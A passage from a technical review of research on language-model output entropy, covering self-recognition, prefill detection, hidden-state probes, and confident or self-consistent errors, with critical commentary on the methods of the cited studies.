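When G. and Lindsey instructed all five models to write and read as pirates, and then as scientists, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also had Llama write under eight personas and process each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the writing and processing personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) also links the entropy drop to this default persona, which post-training mainly shapes.

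### Model size and training stage

G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with eleven post-trained models in four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, a model's entropy was about the same on its own answers as on the other models' answers, or slightly higher. Entropy on a model's own answers became relatively lower as size increased, and at about 70 billion parameters it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats below entropy on the others' answers. The claim in the paper's abstract of a three- to fourfold reduction "across model families and size classes" is therefore too broad.

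The size classes also differ in which developers' models they contain. All the comparison answers came from models with at least 27 billion parameters, so the smallest models may have had higher entropy on their own answers partly because larger models write more predictable prose.

The researchers compared training stages using four 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3. The table shows each version's average entropy on its own text relative to text from other models.

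| Version | As an assistant turn | As a user turn | Without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

SFT and DPO can both use text from other sources, so a model apparently doesn't have to train on its own output to acquire the effect. G. and Lindsey call this surprising and suggest that training on assistant turns makes the model more confident on those turns, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which lowers its entropy further.

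Each version processed its own answers, so both the version and the text changed from one stage to the next. Running the SFT version on the DPO version's answers, and vice versa, would show which change widened the gap. The sequence also comes from a single model, and the order of the stages may matter.

### Entropy and surprise inside the model

The chain reaction requires something in the model that connects the surprise of incoming text to the entropy of the output. G. and Lindsey looked for it in the hidden states of Llama's layer 21. They sorted the states into bins by a quantity such as output entropy or the surprise of the token the model had just read, then averaged the states in each bin. The averages formed ordered curves, so the hidden states contain information about both quantities.

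When the post-trained model processed web text, most of its curves pointed in roughly the same directions as the base model's, but when it processed its own chat replies, they did not. The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of how far the curves keep their shape, but in both accounts their directions no longer match. In a control, Llama processed chats in a single format, with assistant turns written by either Llama or a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two sets of curves were again almost perpendicular.

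This is direct evidence that the hidden states depend on whose text the model is processing. It doesn't identify the cause, because text from a model that small also differs in content and style. Comparing two separate batches of Llama's own replies would show how much the curves vary from one text to another.

To test whether these representations influence the output, G. and Lindsey steered the hidden states towards the averages for particular bins. In the entropy test, the target bins spanned 0.93 nats, so steering across them should have changed output entropy by about that much if the representation controlled it. Output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. Steering towards high surprise, however, raised output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly the difference in surprise between the bins.

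The two tests used different layers and strengths. The researchers steered entropy in layers 4 to 20, by 1.5 times the distance from the overall average to the bin's average, and surprise in layers 0 to 39, by half that distance. Changes in layers 21 to 39 might affect output entropy more than changes in earlier layers do, regardless of what the changes represent. Running both tests with the same layers and strengths would remove this doubt. General disruption probably doesn't explain the surprise result, though, because the effect went in both directions.

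The results suggest only that later layers make little use of this particular representation of entropy, not that nothing inside the model controls it.

### How one token changes the next distribution

The base model's entropy already varies with how surprising its text is. When the base version of Llama continued web text at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed about level. At lower temperatures, which favour unsurprising tokens, entropy fell as the text grew longer, and at a high temperature it rose. Repetition may explain part of the fall, since text generated at low temperatures tends to repeat itself.

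A second experiment avoids that problem by changing a single token. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with output entropy $H$ and added one token with surprise $S$. They then measured the entropy $H'$ of the next distribution. For each context they tried 20 tokens, from the most likely to much less likely ones. The results fitted an approximately linear relation:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

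The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is zero when the token's surprise equals the model's entropy. The slope $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and the intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy when the excess surprise is zero.

The slope was similar for the post-trained model in chats and for both the post-trained and base models on web text. The intercept was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chats. As a hypothetical example, suppose the entropy $H$ is 1 nat and the slope $a$ is 0.3. If the intercept $\beta$ is zero, a token with a surprise of 1 nat leaves entropy at 1 nat, while a token with a surprise of 2 nats raises it to 1.3 nats. If $\beta$ is −0.4, the same two surprises lead to entropies of 0.6 and 0.9 nats, so entropy falls even when the token is twice as surprising as expected.

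When a model samples its own tokens at a temperature of 1, their average surprise equals $H$, so the first term averages to zero and the expected change in entropy is $\beta H$. Under chat formatting, entropy should therefore tend to fall even without a run of unusually predictable tokens.

It is unclear how far this extends into a reply. In every chat test, the added token was the first one of the assistant's reply, where a single word can determine the form of much that follows. Running the same test in the middle of a reply would show whether the negative intercept appears with chat formatting in general or only at the start of replies. The fit also needs caution because both sides of the equation are divided by $H$. Low-entropy contexts can therefore produce large values on both sides at once, which makes the relation look tighter than it is. Fitting each context separately would avoid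 this problem, and the steering test doesn't depend on the fit.

### Settling on a topic before the first token

Surprise might also arise when a reply differs from what the model was going to write. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), while the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting").

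The researchers first sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at a temperature of 1. In all eight domains, the post-trained Llama's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them were on the most common topic. The researchers call the spread over topics semantic entropy, although the term usually refers to the spread over answers with different meanings. A narrow spread means that the prompt largely determines the topic before the model produces a token.

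They then inserted an opening, called a prefill, at the start of the reply, such as "Haggis is". Llama had produced each prefill in response to the prompt that named the topic, so the prefill was on-policy after that prompt but not after the open prompt. In every domain, the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but the figure caption and the abstract both give the direction reported here.) In the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down the topic, which that prompt had left open.

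G. and Lindsey conclude that the prefill conflicts with a topic the model has already settled on. The prefill's wording could also contribute. In one of their transcripts, Llama answers an open prompt about physics with "The concept I've chosen to explain is". "Haggis is" would be an odd way to start a reply in that style, whatever food the model was going to pick. A stricter test would use the same open prompt and wording to compare a prefill on the model's favourite topic with one on another topic.

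### Detecting a prefill when asked

Llama can also report a prefill explicitly. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the question and then say whether someone had. They wanted to know whether this judgment depends on the same surprise signal as entropy does.

A transformer's attention heads store a key vector and a value vector for each token, and use them to retrieve information from that token when processing later ones. The researchers replaced the stored vectors for the user's question with those from the paired prompt. They could do this after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began to assess that answer, so the answer and the activations that produced it stayed the same.

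In one version, Llama answered an open prompt without a prefill and correctly classified the answer as not prefilled. After the researchers swapped in the vectors from the prompt about haggis or another named topic, it wrongly classified the answer as prefilled. The swap caused this error in all eight domains for at least one of the timings they tried. In the reverse version, they prefilled an answer and then swapped in vectors from the prompt that matched it, using the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. This lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

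A late swap reverses the verdict in both directions without changing how surprising any token of the answer is, so surprise alone does not determine the verdict. Llama seems to compare the answer with information stored at the question, and to do so only when it has to give a verdict. In one transcript without a swap, it justified a correct verdict by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Such explanations may not reveal how the model reached its verdict.

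G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into the part within the directions that represent entropy and surprise and the part outside them. The part within those directions left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. These representations therefore play no visible part in this comparison. High output entropy and an explicit report of a prefill can have the same external cause, but neither can substitute for the other.

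The distinction may explain a disagreement in earlier work on whether models recognise their own writing. According to G. and Lindsey, Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer text with low average surprise, whoever wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery found that average surprise poorly predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would claim a text as its own. Both findings can be right if preference depends on average surprise and explicit claims of authorship depend on something else.

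### Familiarity, style and quality

The entropy results don't require the model to identify the author, although the word "recognition" suggests that it does. A model's own text is full of words it would have chosen, and this predictability is enough to lower entropy. Memorised text, such as a famous speech, also produces low entropy although the model didn't write it. The deciding test would compare the model's entropy on its own text with its entropy on equally predictable text by others. If entropy were still lower on its own text, familiarity could not be the whole explanation.

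Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain information beyond average surprise. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on activations were consistently better than perplexity, the exponential of average surprise, at distinguishing models' own summaries of news articles from summaries by people. For Llama models, perplexity didn't reliably beat chance when the prompt was missing. But a classifier may distinguish machine prose from human prose without identifying which model wrote it.

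A model's explicit claims of authorship depend on several cues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that in newer commercial models, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model identified text as inserted, while a conflict with its usual preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that much of the recognition signal disappeared once the compared texts were equally good. Neither finding carries over directly to entropy, because explicit detection in Llama uses a different mechanism. Style and quality are still the obvious things to control for, and one way would be to have another model rewrite Llama's answers without changing their content.

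G. and Lindsey don't know how a model recognizes its own text, but they suspect it uses a mixture of style, persona and comparison with earlier plans. They ran several of the experiments, including those on steering and prefills, only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and all the models they tested are well behind the current frontier. Their prompts were simple, and they didn't test agents, which use tools over many steps and so alternate between their own text and text from elsewhere.

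### Text from tools and documents

Studies of agents show that outside text can raise or lower entropy. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens a model generated after each tool result, and rose more after search results than after Python output. They attribute this to the difference between the outside text and the model's own reasoning, an explanation that fits the results from Llama.

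In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged entropy over the whole passages of reasoning before and after each tool call. In a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy fell by an average of 0.025 nats after calls that another model judged useful and rose by 0.019 nats after those it judged poor. A Llama model of the same size showed a similar pattern, although its entropy barely changed after useful searches. These averages can fall even if entropy jumps briefly after each result, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

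Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaDiana* that entropy often fell after tool results whether the final answer was right or wrong, so a fall in entropy doesn't show that the model is heading towards a correct answer. They calculated entropy from only the most probable tokens, which understates it.

Retrieved documents have mixed effects too. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that three models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set. The increase appeared in all six combinations from two of the sets, but in only one of the six from the other two.

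Entropy on prefilled, quoted or tool-supplied text is therefore not comparable with entropy on the model's own text. Entropy on someone else's words measures how uncertain the model is about what that writer will put next, which may have little to do with its uncertainty about the answer. Suppose an agent's transcript contains 100 tokens of its own at an average of 0.2 nats and 200 tokens of search results at an average of 1.5 nats. The average over the whole transcript is 1.07 nats. If the search returns only 20 tokens at the same average entropy, the transcript average drops to 0.42 nats, although the entropy of the agent's own tokens hasn't changed.

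Excluding outside text solves only part of the problem, because that text also affects the predictions that follow it. This effect varies in direction, so no fixed correction can remove it. A threshold set on ordinary replies needs a separate check on replies that follow a prefill or a tool result.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. If both process the same assistant reply, it is on-policy for at most one of them. If each processes its own reply, the text differs as well as the model. Having each version process both replies in the same format gives four average entropies, which show how much of the difference in entropy depends on which version wrote the text.

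## Wrong answers given with low entropy

After post-training, output entropy is low on most of what a model writes, including many of its mistakes. A wrong answer has low output entropy if the model gave nearly all the probability to the tokens it wrote, and low answer entropy if the model would give the same answer in nearly every sample. Such errors can arise in at least three ways:

- The model gives the right answer reliably under one prompt but a wrong one, with certainty, under another.
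- The model has learned something false, for instance because a misconception is common in its training text.
- The model lacks the fact and invents an answer, but invents the same one every time.

Entropy measured under a single prompt can't detect any of these low-entropy errors, because a wrong answer with 99% probability gives the distribution the same shape as a right one. Other outputs may help, depending on how the error arose. Rewording the question should expose an error if the model answers correctly under other prompts, much as paraphrasing narrowed the chat model's disadvantage in the tests by Cox and colleagues. Detecting a falsehood that the model repeats under every wording requires a reliable source, a different model or a contradiction with the model's answers to related questions. Invented answers often vary between samples, which raises semantic entropy, but an invented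 answer that never varies looks the same as a learned falsehood.

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a probability of 0.95 and another 1,000 answers a probability of 0.5, and both figures are accurate. It makes 500 errors in each group, so half of all its errors are confident ones. A model's probabilities are too high only if its confident answers are wrong more often than those probabilities imply, whatever share of its errors they make up.

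### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer. They had open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters answer trivia questions several times, both by sampling and by always taking the most likely token, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then collected the wrong answers models gave when the same questions came from a child who wanted help with a school project, or from a student named Alice talking to a student named Bob.

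Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy. An answer counted as certain if it passed the threshold $t$ that made the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\#\{\text{wrong, certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right, certainty} < t\}\big)$$

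The threshold was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers are much more common in practice, but using their natural proportion would have lowered the threshold and let more errors pass.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors passed the certainty threshold, depending on the model, setting and measure. For the base version of Mistral 7B in the child setting, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability above the threshold of 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave wrong answers with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, and in some cases with slightly higher certainty.

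Calling some of these answers "certain" overstates the model's confidence. When the top token has a probability of 0.5, output entropy is at least 1 bit. Any imperfect measure of certainty will also leave some errors above the best threshold. If certainty follows normal distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, 10% of errors would pass at an AUROC of 0.96 and 40% at an AUROC of 0.64, and values in this range are ordinary. Errors where the top token has a probability of 0.9 or more are better evidence of confident mistakes.

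Simhi and colleagues also compared the two settings to check whether the high-certainty errors were noise. They divided the number of questions with such errors in both settings by the number with them in either. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this overlap was 27% when certainty was measured by first-token probability, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, it was 17%, compared with 3%. High-certainty errors therefore recurred on the same questions more often than expected by chance.

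Wrong answers are harder to interpret in the student setting than in the child setting. The student prompt describes Alice as the smarter of two students who each need only two right answers out of four to pass, and it leaves Bob to answer. A wrong answer may therefore be a reasonable prediction of what Bob would write. The child setting gives the model no such reason to be wrong.

In both settings, the knowledge test shows only that the model answers correctly under the original prompt. This rules out a missing fact. It also means that asking the question in more than one way could reveal the error, while measuring entropy within the misleading setting could not.

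### Errors repeated in every sample

Repeated sampling under one prompt can't reveal a mistake that every sample contains. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. When the model's most likely answer to a question was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

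On science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in the strongest current systems.

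The low temperature can raise the count of self-consistent errors. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.9 and an alternative 0.1. If its first answer is the wrong one, all 15 samples match it 21% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all 15 match 83% of the time. Many errors that count as self-consistent may therefore have an answer entropy well above zero at a temperature of 1, and sampling at that temperature would catch some of them. If larger models also have sharper distributions, the same effect could explain part of the growing share of self-consistent errors.

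Tan and colleagues then tested how well several measures distinguish each kind of error from correct answers in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

| Measure | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
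| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors by definition. It is zero when all samples agree, and no right answer can score lower, so the AUROC can be at most 0.5, with ties counted as half. A few values are slightly higher, so the measure can't have used exactly the same samples and grouping as the definition. The results for token probability are more informative because the definition doesn't force it to fail. It did little better than chance in most cases, so these errors usually had low uncertainty at the level of tokens as well as answers.

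Tan and colleagues don't know why the errors are consistent, but suggest the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised fine-tuning. Their definition of self-consistent errors also includes invented answers that happen to be the same each time, so the growing share of these errors could reflect learned falsehoods, repeated inventions or both.

### Consistent inventions

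Questions that nobody can answer make it easier to distinguish invented answers from falsehoods a model learned in training. In *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), each model had to respond to 500 such questions from the SelfAware dataset. Graders classed 93% of the replies from Llama-3-8B, 91% from GPT-4o and 88% from Gemini-2.5-Flash as confident fabrications.

Chauhan scored each reply with measures of agreement between samples, measures of token probability, and ratings by other language models. On SelfAware, the best of these scores had an AUROC of 0.59 for Llama and 0.53 for the other two models. For GPT-4o, the probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.675 on ordinary trivia but 0.331 on SelfAware, so the model tended to assign "True" a higher probability for its fabrications than for its acceptable replies.

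The study sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the tokens have high probability. Chauhan calls errors with both properties entrenched, and no measure based on the model's samples or token probabilities should detect them. A judge from another developer might detect them, but not if it lacks the same fact. All the measures failed on SelfAware, which fits this account, but the evidence that the fabrications were repeatable is weak for GPT-4o and Gemini. The chosen agreement measure for these two models was exact matching, which scored zero on every question. A constant score can't show that answers were consistent, yet the threshold placed all of them in the consistent half. For Llama, which had a more informative measure, 62% of replies counted as entrenched and another 27% had high token probability but varied between samples.

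Models repeat some made-up answers because the question has an obvious default. Asked for the occupation of an obscure person, a model may answer "politician" every time because that is the most common answer to questions of that form. Chauhan offers this as the reason GPT-4o and Gemini were sometimes consistent about people with few Wikipedia page views. Comparing answers across names might reveal such defaults. If a model calls nearly every unfamiliar person a politician, that answer is little evidence of any one person's occupation, even when its entropy is low.

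### Errors that come from the prompt

Misleading information in the prompt often makes a model give wrong answers with high confidence, and it can do so even on questions the model would otherwise get right. Correct information also tends to raise confidence, along with accuracy, so a model that copies a false date from a document can have the same low output entropy as one that copies a true date.

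When a model repeats a false claim from its prompt with low entropy, whether the answer is an error depends on the task. Suppose a passage gives 2001 as the year a company was founded, and the real year is 1998. "2001" is right if the user wants to know what the passage contains and wrong if they want the fact, but the entropy is the same however the answer is judged.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, compared errors caused by missing knowledge with errors in using a source passage, across six open models. They tested missing knowledge with questions drawn from Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist. They tested source use with passages that lacked the answer, contradicted known facts or contradicted themselves. Semantic entropy, estimated from ten samples, was the best measure for errors caused by missing knowledge but did poorly on errors in source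 use.

On the self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.469, and average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.510. Hajji and colleagues conclude that contradictory passages lead to consistent answers. A model might, for example, always follow the statement nearer the end. But an AUROC near 0.5 shows only that entropy was similar for right and wrong answers, and it could have been high for both.

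A score called RAUQ did better, at 0.709. It combines the probability $p_t$ of each token with an internal signal, the attention $a_t$ that the model pays to earlier text:

$$c_t = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}, \qquad u = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is a running confidence, $n$ the number of tokens in the answer and $u$ the uncertainty at one layer. The final score is the highest $u$ of any layer. In the original version, $a_t$ is the attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues also tried setting $a_t$ to the average attention to all prompt tokens, on the theory that a model that attends little to its source is more likely to contradict it. This raised the AUROC to 0.722.

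Answer length, rather than the theory, may explain much of the improvement. Attention weights sum to at most 1, so their average over a 300-token prompt can't exceed about 0.003. The second term then almost disappears, and $c_t$ is close to $\alpha p_t$. If the calculation starts from the probability of the first token, every later token adds nearly the same penalty, $\log(1/\alpha)$, and the average penalty grows with the length of the answer. Average surprise alone was barely better than chance on these passages, with an AUROC of 0.504. Comparing answers of equal length, as Braun and colleagues did for reasoning, would show whether length is responsible. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ to maximise the AUROC on a group of benchmarks that included this one, which favours their score over the untuned measures.

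### Whether the missing signal is in the hidden states

Hidden states might separate confident errors from right answers even if entropy can't. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports direct evidence for this, in cases where a model writes the wrong answer while its hidden state contains the right one. The prompts set one key to a word such as "apple", add filler text, set another key to "banana", add more filler and then ask for the first key's value. The value could be any of about 50 words.

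With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word only 20% of the time. A linear probe was trained to predict the right word on the trials where the model chose a wrong one from the list. Using the last layer's hidden state, the probe was correct on 74% of these trials, compared with 8% using a middle layer's and about 2% by chance. The last-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler. When the prompt gave a single key three values in turn and asked for the first, the probe's accuracy was 35% with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer.

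The probe could often decode the right word when the model failed to produce it. It is less clear whether the model was confident in these errors, because the study doesn't report their entropy. In a separate run with the same model, task and length of filler, the best word on the list was on average only 0.56 logits above the best token outside it, or odds of about 7 to 4. A distribution with those odds has an entropy of at least 0.95 bits, although many individual distributions could be sharper than the average suggests.

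The last hidden state also determines the logits, so some of the apparently hidden information may be visible in the output. For example, the right word could be the model's second choice. Counting how often this happened would show how much information a user with access to the logits was missing. Karim and colleagues also trained the probe only on errors. It can identify the right word when the model is known to be wrong, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can detect errors.

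Tan and colleagues' hidden-state probes detected self-consistent errors with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86, where semantic entropy was useless. The hidden states contain something that distinguishes these errors from right answers, but it may not be the answering model's own doubt. When Tan and colleagues gave answers from Qwen2.5-7B to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a probe on the smaller model's hidden states, the AUROC on self-consistent errors in science was 0.813, compared with 0.825 using the answering model's own states. Most of the signal was therefore available to a smaller model that had only processed the question and the answer. The signal might reflect how plausible the answer is, or what kinds of questions tend to go wrong.

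Chauhan trained a probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B to separate right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.72. The probe failed on unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.44 on SelfAware (95% interval 0.35 to 0.52). Chauhan first ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form, and repeating the test without compression gave a similar AUROC of 0.43.

Earlier layers did slightly better. The AUROC was 0.63 at layer 8, 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.61 at layer 24, though only the result at layer 8 remained distinguishable from chance after a correction for testing four layers. So the collapse doesn't extend to all of the model's activations, and it doesn't prove that the last layer lacks the information. A right answer to an unanswerable question is presumably a refusal or a correction, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained on trivia to recognise it. A probe trained on SelfAware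 itself would be a fairer test, but the model gave only 36 acceptable replies, and half of them were held out for evaluation. That probe reached 0.56 at the last layer, which was not distinguishable from chance.

### Separating correctness from difficulty

A probe can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose a model solves 90% of one group of problems and 10% of another group of the same size. A score that identifies only the group has an AUROC of 0.90 over all answers, but it does no better than chance at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same problem.

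*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports one of the higher scores for a correctness probe. The probe used the hidden state of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether its first program would pass the tests. Over 444 programming tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

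Task difficulty could explain much more. The tasks were labeled from easy to hard, but the study doesn't test how well those labels predict success. The probe uses only the prompt, so it gives every program for the same task the same score. At best, that score estimates how often the model solves such a task. It could help decide which programs to test first, but it can't distinguish a confident mistake from a correct attempt at the same problem. The study also doesn't compare the probe with an output entropy baseline, so it doesn't show that the hidden state contains information the output lacks.

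Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested difficulty more thoroughly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It answered logic questions with three options, and Kirin used a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the answer would be right. Kirin kept only solutions that had not stated an answer by then. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the final-answer line, but 56% of the responses in one set gave the right conclusion before that line, so the probe could check an answer instead of predicting it.

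On a first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 more questions, fixed the analysis in advance, and added measures of question difficulty, such as prompt length and proof depth, to the token-probability baseline. Most of the probe's original advantage disappeared, with the new baseline at 0.681 and the probe at 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it might be zero.

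Kirin's comparison pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which entirely removes question difficulty as an explanation. In 73 such pairs, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time, against 52% for the baseline. This is good evidence of a signal beyond difficulty, at least on this task. However, the probe's figure was only 53% on school arithmetic and 57% in another version of the model, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

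Even the 74% doesn't establish that the signal is hidden, because a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens of reasoning chose the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Much of the signal also seems to concern timing. In most pairs from the second set, the answer appeared sooner in the wrong solution. The probe was correct in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others, so it may mainly detect solutions that are about to finish too quickly. That can help predict errors, but the probe would miss a confident wrong answer reached at a normal pace.

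A convincing test of hidden information would therefore compare answers to the same question, match them for length, and include both a reader of the visible text and the best available output measure. It would also need labels that reflect only correctness. In one of Kirin's earlier arithmetic tests, 61% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94% of the answers that the program could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the lower limit were unfinished, so a probe could have scored well by predicting length.

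### Tests on new data

A probe also has to work on questions unlike those it learned from. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. No problem appeared in both training and testing. The models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote the programs and then judged them. The baseline was the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its program was correct. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether a program passed its tests.

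| Model | Measure | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

In Qwen3-Coder, the probe's lead fell from 0.119 to 0.035 and was no longer statistically significant. In gpt-oss, it fell from 0.163 to almost zero. The output probability barely changed, perhaps because it needs no training except the choice of a temperature, so it can't depend on the peculiarities of one language. Changing the benchmark could hurt the probe more. On Qwen3-Coder's solutions to algorithmic puzzles, a probe trained on practical programming tasks had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.815 for the probability of "Yes".

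Much of what carried over to a new language was again information about which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared programs for the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 over all problems. Within problems, the probability of "Yes" was the best measure for Qwen3-Coder. For gpt-oss, trained methods reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems in their training language. Hidden states can therefore contain information about individual programs, but the probes didn't carry it over to a new language.

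A probe might transfer better if it used only the part of the hidden state that controls the model's judgment. Campos and colleagues searched for six dimensions that would transfer the model's verdict when their values were copied from one program's hidden state into another's. They then trained a probe on those dimensions to predict the verdict, "Yes" or "No", using only programs that the model had judged correctly. They took the probe's confidence in its prediction as a sign that the model's verdict was right. In Qwen3-Coder, this score had an AUROC of 0.728 in a new language, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the full state and 0.643 for the probability of the verdict. Random sets of six dimensions did worse.

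In gpt-oss, the same approach did no better than the ordinary probe. At some layers, copying six dimensions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, so these dimensions drive the judgment there. But a probe on them predicted whether the verdict was correct no better than a probe on random dimensions.

### Combining internal and output scores

Probes and output measures miss different errors, so combining them may catch more than either does alone. The gain depends on what the output measure already includes. In Kirin's tests, a probe improved decisions about when the model should abstain. But an early probe added nothing measurable once the baseline included how many finished samples agreed, because on average that agreement already supplied the useful part of the signal.

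That average says little about errors on which all the samples agree. Agreement can't help there, and a probe with a modest AUROC may be worth more than it appears to be over all answers. Tests of combined scores should therefore report results separately for answers with low entropy. Tan and colleagues come closest to this. They added a second model, the verifier, which processes the question and the answer, and combined its probe with the original one:

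$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{answering model}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation questions. On self-consistent errors, the method raised the AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. When they came from different sets, the AUROC range rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

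A verifier can help because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Larger verifiers help more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which gives the answering model's hidden state no weight. In that case, the extra information about confident errors came from the stronger verifier rather than from uncertainty inside the answering model.

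## Stated confidence compared with output entropy

A user can ask a model how sure it is of an answer, and the model will reply with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". The user doesn't need access to the logits to get this stated confidence. If the model only puts its token probabilities into words, its stated confidence is a cruder version of information already in the output distribution. But stated confidence could reveal doubt that output entropy misses if the model evaluates the answer separately.

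### How a model arrives at its rating

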